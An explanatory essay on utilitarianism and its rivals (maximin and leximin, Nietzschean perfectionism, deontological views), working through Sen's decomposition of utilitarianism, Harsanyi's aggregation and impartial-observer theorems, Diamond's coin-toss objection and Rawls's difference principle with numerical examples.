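# Utilitarianism and its rivals: maximin, Nietzschean perfectionism and deontological theories of distribution

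## What utilitarianism says and what it means to test it against a rival

Utilitarianism is the moral view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being in total, adding together everyone's. Jeremy Bentham gave the first clear statement of it in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it in the nineteenth century. Economists have used it ever since as a standard for taxes, laws and other public decisions. Well-being means how well a person's life goes for that person. Bentham thought it consisted in pleasure and the absence of pain. Many later utilitarians identify it with getting what one prefers, or would prefer if rational and well informed.

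For a society of n people the view comes down to one line of arithmetic:

W = u1 + u2 + ... + un

Here u1 is the well-being of person 1, u2 that of person 2 and so on, and W is the goodness of the whole state of affairs. The state with the larger W is better, and the right act or law is the one that leads to the largest W available. How the total is divided makes no difference in itself, so the lists (10, 10, 10) and (0, 10, 20) have the same W. John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, follows Sidgwick in breaking such ties in favor of the more equal list, but one extra unit for the third person, giving (0, 10, 21), makes the unequal list better.

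Several other criteria compete with the sum of welfare. Maximin ranks distributions by the level of the worst-off person. Nietzschean perfectionism ranks them by the highest human achievements. Deontological theories, roughly those that do not define right action as maximizing some good, assess distributions by rights, desert and claims.

### The three parts of the criterion

The economist Amartya Sen divides utilitarianism into three claims. The division appears in full in the introduction that he wrote with the philosopher Bernard Williams, where Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, list:

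- consequentialism: the rightness of acts, rules and institutions depends only on how good the resulting states of affairs are;
- welfarism: the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on people's well-being in it;
- sum-ranking: to get from individual well-being to the goodness of the whole, one adds.

John Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* gives a similar list with a fourth item, hedonism, the claim that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Broome regards the combination of all four as old-fashioned. A utilitarian can give up hedonism and keep the rest, so the formula uses u without assuming a particular theory of what makes a life go well.

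Each of Sen's three parts of utilitarianism discards information. Welfarism reduces all the facts about a society, such as who owns what, who promised what to whom and who looks after whose children, to n numbers, one for each person's welfare. Adding these numbers gives a single total, which doesn't show who has which number or how far apart the numbers are. Consequentialism extends the restriction from states of affairs to conduct, so that an act is judged only by its effect on the total, regardless of "who is doing what to whom". Sen and Williams compare the place of persons in this scheme to that of individual petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption.

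They mean that as a complaint, though a utilitarian can accept most of the description. Promises, attachments and plans still count for a utilitarian, because breaking a promise or wrecking a plan usually makes someone's life go worse, and the u's include that loss. The dispute is over whether such things matter only because, and only to the extent that, they affect how well people's lives go.

Because the parts are separable, critics can attack one without attacking the others. Sen (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, criticized utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism. Ng (1990), who wants to rehabilitate utilitarianism, also separates the parts. He treats welfarism as a doctrine about the goodness of consequences and writes it as a general function, W = W(u1, u2, ..., un), which leaves open how the individual utilities combine. W could be their sum or their minimum.

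### Total and average

Utilitarians also have to decide what to maximize when the number of people can change. Total utilitarians maximize W, while average utilitarians maximize W divided by the number of people. According to Broome, the average version became dominant among utilitarian economists in the later twentieth century.

Suppose three people each have 10 units of utility, and a policy would add a fourth person with 6 without affecting the others. The total rises from 30 to 36 and the average falls from 10 to 9, so total utilitarians favor the policy and average utilitarians oppose it. Rawls points out that, on the total view, adding people is always better as long as the average falls slowly enough, however low it gets. Six people with 6 each also have a total of 36, and 400 people with 0.1 each have a total of 40.

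Economists adopted the average to express a concern for making people better off, but Broome argues that it fails to do so. If the fourth person arrives with 14, the average rises to 11, but none of the original three is better off.

None of this arises when the population is fixed. Total and average utilitarians rank distributions over the same people identically, because dividing every total by the same n does not change their order. Utilitarianism's disagreement with maximin, perfectionism and deontological theories does not depend on population size, so a fixed population separates it from the dispute between total and average utilitarians.

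### Three distributions and four verdicts

This example compares three ways that three people's lives might go. The numbers are levels of well-being, not incomes. A utilitarian may well favor equal incomes because money does more for the poor than for the rich, but the numbers already include any such effect. The example assumes for now that a unit of well-being is the same amount whoever has it.

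| Distribution | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 21 | 45 | 4 | 21 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 38 | 42 | 1 | 38 |

The sum ranks B first, then C, then A. Maximin ranks them A, B, C. Maximax, which ranks distributions by the level of the best-off or most excellent person, ranks them C, B, A. The disagreement depends on somebody losing whenever somebody else gains. A fourth distribution that gave all three people more than they have in B would beat B under all three rules.

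Maximin, when applied to well-being, differs from utilitarianism only in ranking outcomes by the lowest level of well-being instead of the sum. Someone who accepts it can still hold that only outcomes matter and that only well-being makes outcomes good. Sen and Williams cite this version, common in economics, as welfarist consequentialism without the sum. The two rules also require different information. Sen (1974) observes in *Rawls versus Bentham* that the utilitarian rule uses only differences in well-being, while maximin uses only levels. In the move from A to B, person 1 loses 6 while the others gain 10 and 11, and a utilitarian needs to know only that the net gain is 15. Maximin prefers A because its lowest level is 10, compared with 4 in B, and it ignores the gains to the other two people. It would still prefer A if B left person 1 with 9 and the others with 1000 each. Sen concludes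 that each rule leaves out half of what people ordinarily consider when they judge a distribution, since they care both about how badly off someone is and about how much someone stands to gain.

Rawls's own theory, to which economists usually trace maximin, gives up welfarism as well as adding up well-being. As Sen (1979) notes in *Equality of What?*, Rawls measures people's positions by social primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, and not by well-being.

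Perfectionists disagree with utilitarians first about what the numbers should measure. Rawls groups the two views together because both define the good first and then define the right as whatever produces the most of it. For a perfectionist the good is human excellence, such as great art, knowledge or character, whether or not it pleases anyone. If the 38 in C measures the achievement of a great composer, a Nietzschean perfectionist will prefer C to B and accept what happens to the other two people. If it measures unusual comfort, the perfectionist has no reason to care about it. Maximax applied to well-being is therefore only a stand-in for perfectionism, but a useful one, because it also ranks distributions by the best life in each. A perfectionist can also add up the excellence in all three lives and, if the table measures excellence, would then choose B.

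A deontologist first asks how each distribution in the table came about. Perhaps everyone started at A and person 3 produced C by taking from the others by force. Perhaps persons 1 and 2 freely gave most of what they had to person 3. Perhaps person 1 has only 4 in B because the other two broke an agreement. These histories don't change the numbers, so they don't change a utilitarian's verdict either, unless they will have some further effect on well-being.

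Deontological theories reject welfarism, consequentialism, or both. Sen and Williams give an example that challenges welfarism. Mr. A would rather not read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that Ms. B not read it. The second desire matters more if desires are weighed by strength, but a believer in rights may give it less weight because what Ms. B reads is her own affair. Broome describes a case that challenges consequentialism. The police hold a man they know is innocent, but the public thinks he is guilty of a terrible crime, and there will be riots and many deaths unless the police punish him. Someone might agree that the riots would be the worse outcome and still think it wrong to punish him.

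### Two things a contrast can test

Philosophers usually compare utilitarianism with a rival to find out whether utilitarianism is true. Sen describes two ways of doing so. The more direct is to work out what the principle implies in a particular case and compare the result with one's own judgment. For example, moving from A to B takes person 1 from 10 to 4, while the other two gain 21 between them. Anyone who feels sure that their gain does not make person 1's loss acceptable has some evidence against maximizing the sum, though not conclusive evidence, since the judgment could be mistaken. Rawls recommends changing sometimes the principle and sometimes the judgment until the two fit, and he calls the result reflective equilibrium.

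The other way is to test the principle against something more fundamental, most famously with the veil of ignorance. In this thought experiment, people choose the principles for their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, gifted or not. Since nobody can favor their own position, a principle that they would all choose has some claim to be fair. The economist John Harsanyi argues that a rational person behind the veil would choose the utilitarian criterion, while Rawls argues that such a person would reject it. Sen finds it very unclear what people would choose there, and doubts that prudent choice under imagined ignorance is a good guide to moral judgment in real situations.

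A contrast can also show whether utilitarianism has determinate content, meaning that, given the facts, it yields one ranking and excludes others. This depends on whether a utilitarian has to say that B is better than A, not on whether B really is better. Determinacy is a much lower standard than truth. For example, ranking societies by the height of their tallest member is definite but plainly absurd.

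Definiteness is nevertheless the more basic of the two, because a critic who offers B as a counterexample assumes that utilitarians are committed to it. If a utilitarian answers that a fall from 10 to 4 is a far greater loss than six units, and rescores it until A has the largest sum, this removes both the counterexample and the disagreement with maximin about this case. Sen considers a general version of this reply, in which one first decides how much each person's gains matter and then chooses utility numbers to match. Utilitarianism defended in this way meets little resistance, he writes, "mainly because it says so little". Utilitarianism makes a real claim only if the numbers describe something about people's lives that could be established independently of the moral conclusion, as utilitarians have traditionally insisted they do.

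Utilitarians themselves debate how far their doctrine can be redefined. Harsanyi excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The economist Peter Hammond revises "utility" to take account of rights, and grants that the result may bear little relation to what people prefer. Sen and Williams doubt that a theory changed this much can still be called utilitarianism. *Human Welfare*, the London Review of Books review of their volume, also discusses how far the definition can be stretched, and notes that much depends on how one conceives of welfare.

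### Three doubts about content

"Maximize the sum of well-being" may lack determinate content because well-being may have no fixed scale. The totals 30, 45 and 42 are meaningful only if a unit of well-being is as large for person 1 as for person 3. Preferences do not establish this. If we know only that person 1 prefers A to B and person 3 prefers B to A, we cannot tell which of them has more at stake. Broome reports that a great many economists gave up utilitarianism for this reason. They kept only the Pareto principle, under which one state of affairs is better than another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. This principle cannot rank A, B and C, because every move between them makes someone worse off.

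Another doubt is whether the instruction to maximize the good rules anything out. A deontologist who refuses to punish the innocent man could describe the refusal as bringing about the best outcome, on a ranking that counts an unjust punishment as worse than any riot. Philosophers call this restatement consequentializing. If every moral theory can be restated this way, the instruction to maximize excludes nothing, and whatever is distinctive in utilitarianism has to come from welfarism and from adding up welfare.

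Utilitarians can also assign the same W to every outcome but disagree about which acts are right. Suppose that a general rule of keeping promises does more for total well-being than any alternative, but that keeping one particular promise would lower the total. Rule utilitarians hold that keeping it is right, because the best rule requires it, while direct utilitarians hold that keeping it is wrong. Broome notes that the two camps still generally agree about which rules people should adopt.

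## The case for adding up well-being

Someone could agree that only well-being makes an outcome good but combine people's levels of well-being in some way other than addition, so utilitarians need a separate argument for the sum. Early utilitarians hardly gave one. Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good tendencies for each person it affects, do the same for its bad tendencies, and take the balance, but Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify the summing. Mill wrote only that, because people's own happiness is good for them, the general happiness is "a good to the aggregate of all persons". Someone who gave extra weight to the happiness of the worst-off could also accept that claim.

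Defenders of adding up well-being have relied on a comparison between society and one prudent person and, since the 1950s, on Harsanyi's theorems about choice under risk.

### Society as one prudent person

Rawls opposes utilitarianism, but he sets out its comparison between a person and a society with some sympathy. People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later. If distributions A (10, 10, 10) and B (4, 20, 21) described three stages of one life instead of three people, a prudent person would accept the worse first stage in B because the later stages more than make up for it. The utilitarian asks why a society may not weigh the losses of some members against the gains of others in the same way.

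The philosopher J. J. C. Smart observed that it is rational to accept the pain of a visit to the dentist to prevent a worse toothache later. He asked why it is not equally rational to choose a similar pain for Jones if nothing else will spare Robinson the toothache. Rawls finds hints of the same reasoning in Sidgwick, who at one point seems to treat the good of everyone as made up of the goods of different individuals, just as one person's good is made up of the goods of successive moments.

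The link between one person and many is an imaginary spectator who is impartial, knows all the relevant facts and has perfect sympathy, so that other people's pleasures and pains produce matching feelings in him. He puts himself in each person's place in turn, the pains cancel some of the pleasures, and the strength of his final approval matches the net sum. Rawls traces this figure to David Hume and Adam Smith, and *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977) also names Smith's spectator as one of its sources. As an argument for adding, however, this is largely circular, because the spectator approves of the largest sum as a result of his sympathy responding equally to every unit of pleasure or pain. A spectator who felt the suffering of the worst-off more keenly would be just as impartial but would approve of a different outcome.

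### The separateness of persons

Rawls objects to the comparison. The person who goes to the dentist is the same person who escapes the toothache, whereas in the move from A to B person 1 drops from 10 to 4 and gets nothing back. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He thinks the right principle for regulating anything depends on the nature of that thing. Since a society consists of many people with separate aims, we have no reason to expect a principle for one person's choices to suit a society.

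Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, replies that every theory of justice has to merge people's interests. Such a theory ranks alternative states of society, just as an individual does, and Rawls agrees with Bentham that the ranking should reflect individual satisfactions. Whichever formula is used, it combines many people's interests into a single ranking. Arrow is also unpersuaded by the complaint that utilitarians sacrifice some people for the benefit of others. Maximin too requires sacrifices from the better-off whenever this would help the worst-off, and Rawls wants the talents of the more able to serve the less able, about which Arrow asks, "Is this not using some people as means?"

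This answers the charge that merging interests is in itself a mistake, but it doesn't answer a narrower complaint. In one life, a later gain compensates for an earlier loss because the same person has both. Maximin also produces a single ranking, but it never lets gains to people who are already better off make up for a loss to the worst-off. The utilitarian does, and so has to explain why a gain to one person can offset a loss to another who isn't compensated.

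Rawls suggests a thought experiment that keeps people separate. He asks which principles someone would choose for a society if he knew that he would split into all its members, each with their own life and memories, and cared about each of them as he cares about himself. Rawls admits that the answer is unclear, but he thinks that maximizing total well-being no longer looks like the natural choice.

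Even if Rawls's objection succeeds completely, it defeats only one argument for adding up well-being. Rawls himself grants that, even if the objection is right, people choosing principles for their society from a fair starting point might still choose utilitarianism.

### Measuring utility with a gamble

Harsanyi's two main theorems rely on VNM utility, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theory of it in 1944. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains it using fruit as an example.

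Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, with apples somewhere in between. We can find out where by offering her a choice between an apple for certain and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. If p is close to 1 she takes the gamble, and if it is close to 0 she takes the apple. At some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.6, her VNM utility for an apple is 0.6 on a scale that puts coconuts at 0 and bananas at 1.

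Utilities of this kind have a convenient property. Suppose that a pear is worth as much to Ann as a 0.9 chance of a banana, and that a coin toss will decide whether she gets an apple or a pear. She can replace each fruit by the gamble that she finds equally good. Her overall chance of a banana is then

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

So the utility of the coin toss is 0.75, which is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call this average the expected utility. Ann always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

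The method works only if her ranking of gambles meets four conditions:

- completeness: she can compare any two gambles;
- transitivity: if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she ranks x at least as high as z;
- continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that changes in probability cannot offset it;
- independence: if she ranks one gamble above another, mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both does not reverse her ranking.

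The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If coconuts were at 10 and bananas at 30, apples would be at 22, still six-tenths of the way up. Bob's scale may also run from 0 for coconuts to 1 for bananas, but this is only a convention and does not mean that a banana does as much for him as for Ann. It is a further question whether Ann's numbers measure how well her life goes.

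Harsanyi took the rankings to be people's preferences. Greaves reinterprets them as rankings of what is better or worse for each person, as do Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, so that the theorems do not depend on the view that well-being is getting what one prefers.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi places an impartial observer behind the veil of ignorance. The observer has an equal chance of being each member of society and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The economist William Vickrey had suggested a similar idea in a 1945 paper on another subject, but according to Arrow, later writers had overlooked it.

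On Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's premises, one prospect is at least as good as another if and only if a rational and sympathetic observer with an equal chance of taking anyone's place would rank it at least as high. The observer is rational in that his ranking satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory. He is sympathetic in that, if he were certain to take a particular person's place, he would rank prospects by how good they are for that person.

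The calculation is short. With n people, the observer has a chance of 1/n of receiving each person's utility, so the expected utility of a state of society is

(1/n)u1 + (1/n)u2 + ... + (1/n)un

This is average utility, which ranks states in the same order as the sum when the population is fixed. If the levels in A, B and C are utilities on the observer's scale, A is worth 10 to him, B is worth 15, and C, with (1, 3, 38), is worth 14, so he chooses B.

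To use the formula, the observer has to place everyone on one scale. Because he sympathizes with Ann, he ranks the gambles he would face as Ann the way she does, and two expected-utility scales for the same ranking can differ only in their zero and unit. He fixes these by comparing being Ann with being Bob. Suppose he puts being Ann with a coconut at 2 and being Ann with a banana at 12, while the corresponding numbers for Bob are 2 and 7. An apple, six-tenths of the way up Ann's range, is then at 8. If a strawberry is eight-tenths of the way up Bob's range, it is at 6. The observer values the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry at 7, the average of the two. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, note that this procedure turns every comparison between people into a comparison within the observer's own ranking.

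The observer's utilities already reflect his caution about risk, so averaging them does not mean gambling recklessly with his whole life. If he would not exchange a comfortable life for an even chance of luxury or poverty, he puts comfort more than halfway up the scale from poverty to luxury. Arrow thinks that Rawls overlooks this when he says that the average principle assumes indifference to risk. Rawls accepts elsewhere that an average principle built on VNM utility can allow for a great deal of caution.

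Another common complaint is that nobody ever took the gamble. Rawls, whose own theory also rests on a hypothetical choice, rejects this complaint. He imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximizes average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen the average principle behind the veil of ignorance even at the risk of being a slave. Most people find this outrageous, but Rawls says the slaves cannot answer by pointing out that the choice never took place. They have to show that people would reject the principle. Rawls tries to do this with choosers who, unlike Harsanyi's, may not assume that they have an equal chance of being anyone.

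Arrow concedes that observers with different utility functions would maximize different averages. If another observer thought that Bob had twice as much at stake as Ann, he could reverse the first observer's verdict on who should get the better fruit. The argument shows that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions will add up well-being, but not how he should compare one person's well-being with another's.

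### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi published another argument in 1955, and it needs no veil of ignorance. Nobody has to imagine being anybody else. Greaves lists its three premises:

- The ranking of prospects as better or worse for each person satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory.
- So does the ranking of prospects as better or worse overall.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

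Economists call the last premise ex ante Pareto. "Ex ante" means that it applies to people's prospects before anyone knows how a gamble will turn out. From these premises Harsanyi derived a formula for the overall value of any prospect:

W = a1u1 + a2u2 + ... + anun

Each u is a person's VNM utility, and each a is that person's weight, a positive number. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a two-person case to show why the conclusion involves addition even though none of the premises does.

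Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8. We also set overall value at 0 when each gets a coconut and 1 when each gets a banana. Let w be the overall value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v the overall value of giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana. We want to find the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

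We can start with an easier outcome, in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. For Ann, the apple is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.6 chance of a banana and a 0.4 chance of a coconut. Bob gets his coconut either way, so by ex ante Pareto the apple and the gamble are equally good overall. This outcome therefore has an overall value of 0.6w. By the same reasoning, the outcome in which Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry has an overall value of 0.8v.

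Suppose Ann and Bob could face either of two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall.

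Because overall value obeys expected utility theory, the value of each toss is the average of the values of its two results. If x is the value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, then

0.5x + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 × 0.6w + 0.5 × 0.8v

and therefore x = 0.6w + 0.8v. This is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. Expected utility theory adds up the possible results of a gamble. Ex ante Pareto makes it irrelevant whether Ann and Bob receive their good results together or in different states of the world. Between them, these premises turn addition over possibilities into addition over people.

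The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992. In practice people's fortunes are often linked, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless, since a moral theory can cover cases that are merely possible.

### What fixes the weights

The premises put few limits on w and v. Both have to be positive, and they have to add up to 1 because the outcome in which Ann and Bob each get a banana has a value of 1. We can compare the outcome just discussed, which gives Ann a utility of 0.6 and Bob 0.8, with one that gives Ann 0.9 and Bob 0.3.

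| Weights | Ann 0.6, Bob 0.8 | Ann 0.9, Bob 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 0.5, Bob 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Ann 0.75, Bob 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two sets of weights give opposite verdicts, and both satisfy every premise of the theorem.

Unequal weights may reflect only the choice of units, not a judgment that Bob's well-being matters less. Fleurbaey and colleagues explain a point of Sen's that if someone halves all of Bob's utility numbers, which leaves his ranking of gambles unchanged, Bob's weight has to double to keep the overall ranking the same. One can also choose units that make every weight equal to 1, which turns the formula into an unweighted sum. The existence of such units is therefore no evidence that the theorem treats people equally.

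Harsanyi's original condition was weaker than the one above. It required only that two prospects be equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, which allowed weights of zero or less. The stronger condition makes the weights positive. Once everyone's scale is set, the weights are unique only if, for each person, some pair of prospects differs in value for that person alone. If Ann and Bob had exactly the same utility in every prospect, for example, weights of 1 and 1 would produce the same ranking as weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

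For equal weights in a morally interesting sense, the utilitarian has to be able to compare Ann's level of well-being with Bob's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then add a principle of impartiality, under which reshuffling the same levels of well-being among people makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Let p and q be two levels. Ann at p and Bob at q must be as good as Ann at q and Bob at p, so

uA(p) + uB(q) = uA(q) + uB(p)

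Here uA and uB are the scales on which overall value is the sum of Ann's and Bob's well-being. Rearranging the equation shows that moving from p to q adds the same amount on Bob's scale as on Ann's. This holds for any two levels, so the scales differ by at most a constant, which cancels out in comparisons between outcomes. Impartiality refers only to levels of well-being, but together with the theorem it determines how much each person's gains count.

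In the impartial observer argument, people count equally because the observer has an equal chance of being any of them. Harsanyi did not regard this as an extra moral assumption. In a passage that appears in the online essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, he wrote that rational impersonal preferences must follow average utility "without any additional ethical postulates". This is true if a preference must assume equal chances to count as impersonal. But an observer with a two-thirds chance of being Ann and a one-third chance of being Bob could be just as rational, and would give Ann twice Bob's weight. The equal chances express a moral demand for impartiality, which few people would want to give up.

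Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also argues for equal weights, but without using gambles. Following the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, Ng takes as his unit the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. He adds a premise which, in a society of two, implies that x is better than y if one person prefers x and the other is indifferent. Suppose that Ann gains one unit and Bob loses slightly less than one, too little for him to notice. Bob is indifferent, so the change is an improvement, and Ann's unit must count for at least as much as Bob's. The same argument with their names exchanged shows that Bob's unit must count for at least as much as Ann's, so the units must count equally. Critics can reply that a barely noticeable change may matter more to one person than to another.

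### A gamble that is better for everyone

Egalitarians can question the step in the proof that treats the "together" and "apart" tosses as equally good. In the "together" toss, Ann and Bob either both get the fruit they like or both miss out, while in the "apart" toss exactly one of them gets the fruit they like. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer the "together" toss, even though neither Ann nor Bob does.

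The conflict is sharper with larger numbers. Suppose Ann and Bob, whose utilities are on a common scale, can have either a guaranteed 5 each or a coin toss that gives the winner 11 and the loser 0. The toss has an expected utility of 5.5 for each of them, so it is better for both and, by ex ante Pareto, better overall. A utilitarian agrees, since the total is 11 rather than 10. But an egalitarian may think that 5 each is better than either unequal outcome, one of which is certain to follow from the toss. The egalitarian may therefore object to choosing a gamble when they already know they will regret the outcome.

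According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, several critics, including Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, respond by keeping the Pareto principle for known outcomes but giving it up for uncertain prospects. This blocks the theorem, but an egalitarian who forbids the toss makes both Ann's and Bob's prospects worse, and cannot justify this to either of them by appealing to their interests at the time. The Pareto condition appealed to Harsanyi because it excludes any interests of a state or a culture beyond those of individuals. The two sides disagree largely about whether equality is such an impersonal interest or a claim that the loser has against the winner.

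Ex ante Pareto is also less attractive when people disagree about the facts. Ann and Bob may both welcome a large bet because each feels sure of winning. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their empirical beliefs. The fruit example avoids this problem because everyone in it knows the probabilities.

### Diamond's coin toss

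The economist Peter Diamond attacked a different premise in 1967. Suppose that Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single dose of medicine that cannot be divided. Whoever gets it will have a utility of 2, and the other will have 1. If their utilities are weighted equally, the total is 3 whoever gets the medicine. A coin toss also has an expected total of 3, so a utilitarian who follows Harsanyi has no reason to prefer the toss to giving the medicine to Ann.

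Many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. If they are right, the overall ranking violates independence, the principle that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either. Diamond did not deny that independence is reasonable for an individual. If Ann is indifferent between tea and coffee, she gains nothing by tossing a coin to choose between them. But in the medicine case, Bob has something to gain from the toss.

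Without independence, society can use formulas other than the sum and still respect ex ante Pareto. It could, for example, multiply people's expected utilities. Giving the medicine to Ann then scores 2 × 1 = 2, while the toss scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The toss that egalitarians reject also scores higher than its alternative under this formula, since 5.5 × 5.5 is more than 5 × 5. Diamond's objection is about the fairness of people's chances, while the egalitarian objection is about the resulting distribution, so someone who accepts both would have to give up two of Harsanyi's premises.

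Harsanyi disagreed, arguing that people who choose on behalf of a whole society should meet standards of rationality at least as high as those for private choices, and that independence is one of these standards. Once the coin has landed, one person has the medicine and the other does not, just as if there had been no toss. He also argued that giving moral value to randomization leads to policies that hardly anyone would accept. It might, for instance, favor a lottery that reassigned existing fortunes but left the same number of people rich and the same number poor. A utilitarian can still recommend lotteries to guard against favoritism or resentment, because these affect well-being.

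Defenders of the toss face a further difficulty if the coin favors Ann. The official must again choose between giving her the medicine and tossing a coin, and a general preference for tossing would require another toss. The obvious answer is that Bob has already had his chance, but this makes the history of the decision part of what matters.

In *Social welfare functions and fairness*, Karni (1996) develops that thought into a defense of the sum by including the fairness of the procedure in the description of a social state. "Ann gets the medicine because an official chose her" and "Ann gets it after a fair toss" are then different states, and people who care about how such decisions are made may assign them different utilities. The toss is no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts, so preferring it does not violate independence, and Karni shows that a welfare function of Harsanyi's kind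 survives Diamond's criticism. The defense works best if unfair treatment really is worse for Bob. If we may redescribe outcomes to avoid any counterexample, without identifying an effect on anyone's well-being, independence no longer excludes anything.

### Adding without gambles

A third theorem, which Marcus Fleming proved in 1952 and Harsanyi endorsed, avoids these disputes because it does not involve risk. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, which of them is better does not depend on how anyone else is doing. The theorem requires at least three people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a small gain for Ann as a unit and find successive gains for Bob and for a third person, Cat, that are each worth as much as Ann's. They then measure Ann's further gains against Bob's first gain. By separability, these gains remain equal in value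 whatever the others have. If Ann has three such gains, Bob four and Cat two, the outcome is as good as one in which Ann has nine and the others none, so outcomes can be compared by counting gains.

The marks measure moral value, so the count is a sum of well-being only if equal steps in moral value are also equal steps in well-being. Harsanyi held that critics have to defeat all three theorems to refute his case for utilitarianism. An egalitarian would challenge this theorem by denying separability. Whether it is better to raise Ann from 4 to 6 or Bob from 8 to 11 may depend on whether Cat is at 4, like Ann, or at 11, even though neither choice affects Cat.

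## Maximin: judging a society by its worst-off members

Egalitarians who refuse to add up well-being need another way to get from people's separate levels to a ranking of distributions. Maximin is the simplest. It scores each distribution by its smallest number:

W = min(u1, u2, ..., un)

Rawls made maximin famous, but he defended a different principle, and some well-known objections to maximin do not apply to his principle.

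### Ties and leximin

Maximin ranks distributions only by their lowest level, so it produces many ties. B from the earlier example, (4, 20, 21), and a new distribution D, (4, 5, 6), both have a lowest level of 4. Maximin therefore ranks them as equally good, although two people are much better off in B and nobody is worse off. This ranking conflicts with the Pareto principle, which nearly everyone in the debate accepts.

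Leximin removes the conflict. It lists the levels in each distribution from lowest to highest and compares the two lists entry by entry. The better distribution is the one with the higher level at the first entry where they differ. B and D both start with 4, but B's next entry is 20 and D's is 5, so B is better. Two distributions are equally good only if their ordered lists are identical, as with (4, 20, 21) and (21, 4, 20). Shenoy and Martin set out Rawls's own version, which compares economic classes instead of individuals. Society first maximizes the welfare of a representative member of the worst-off class, then that of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off.

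Leximin's tie-breaking rule does not weaken the priority it gives to the worst-off. If one person is at 4 and a million people are at 6, leximin favors raising the one person to 4.1 even if this pushes everyone else down to 5. The utilitarian sum would fall by almost a million.

### A rule for choice, a criterion of equity and a principle for institutions

Writers use "maximin" to mean three different things. The oldest is a rule for choice under uncertainty, which Rawls illustrates with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The person choosing doesn't know which of three circumstances will occur.

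| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.3 |
| 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.3 |
| 3 | −5 | 6 | 8 | −5 | 3.0 |

Under the maximin rule, the person should make decision 3, because its worst result, a loss of $500, is better than the worst result of either other decision. Someone who thought the circumstances equally likely, and cared only about the average gain, would choose one of the other two.

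If the columns stand for three people instead of three circumstances, the same arithmetic gives a criterion of equity, which ranks distributions by the position of the worst-off person. Someone can accept this criterion without accepting the rule for choice. A person who loses a gamble also had the chance of winning it, whereas in a distribution the gains and losses go to different people. Someone could therefore take risks freely with their own money and still put the worst-off first in matters of justice. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the rule and the criterion "two very different things" and sets out to defend the criterion without using the rule.

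Rawls's difference principle is more specific than either, and forms part of the second of his two principles of justice. The first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of association and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. They must be attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects whatever class they were born into. They must also be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which is the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the second principle as securing for everyone a guaranteed minimum of income, wealth and other all-purpose means. The difference principle requires institutions to make that minimum as high as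 they can.

Rawls puts liberty before fair opportunity and fair opportunity before the difference principle, so no gain in income can justify restricting basic liberty. He gives the example of a military draft that exempts students. The exemption might be an efficient way to staff the army while encouraging people to acquire useful skills, but conscription interferes so drastically with liberty that Rawls would not choose who has to serve on grounds of efficiency.

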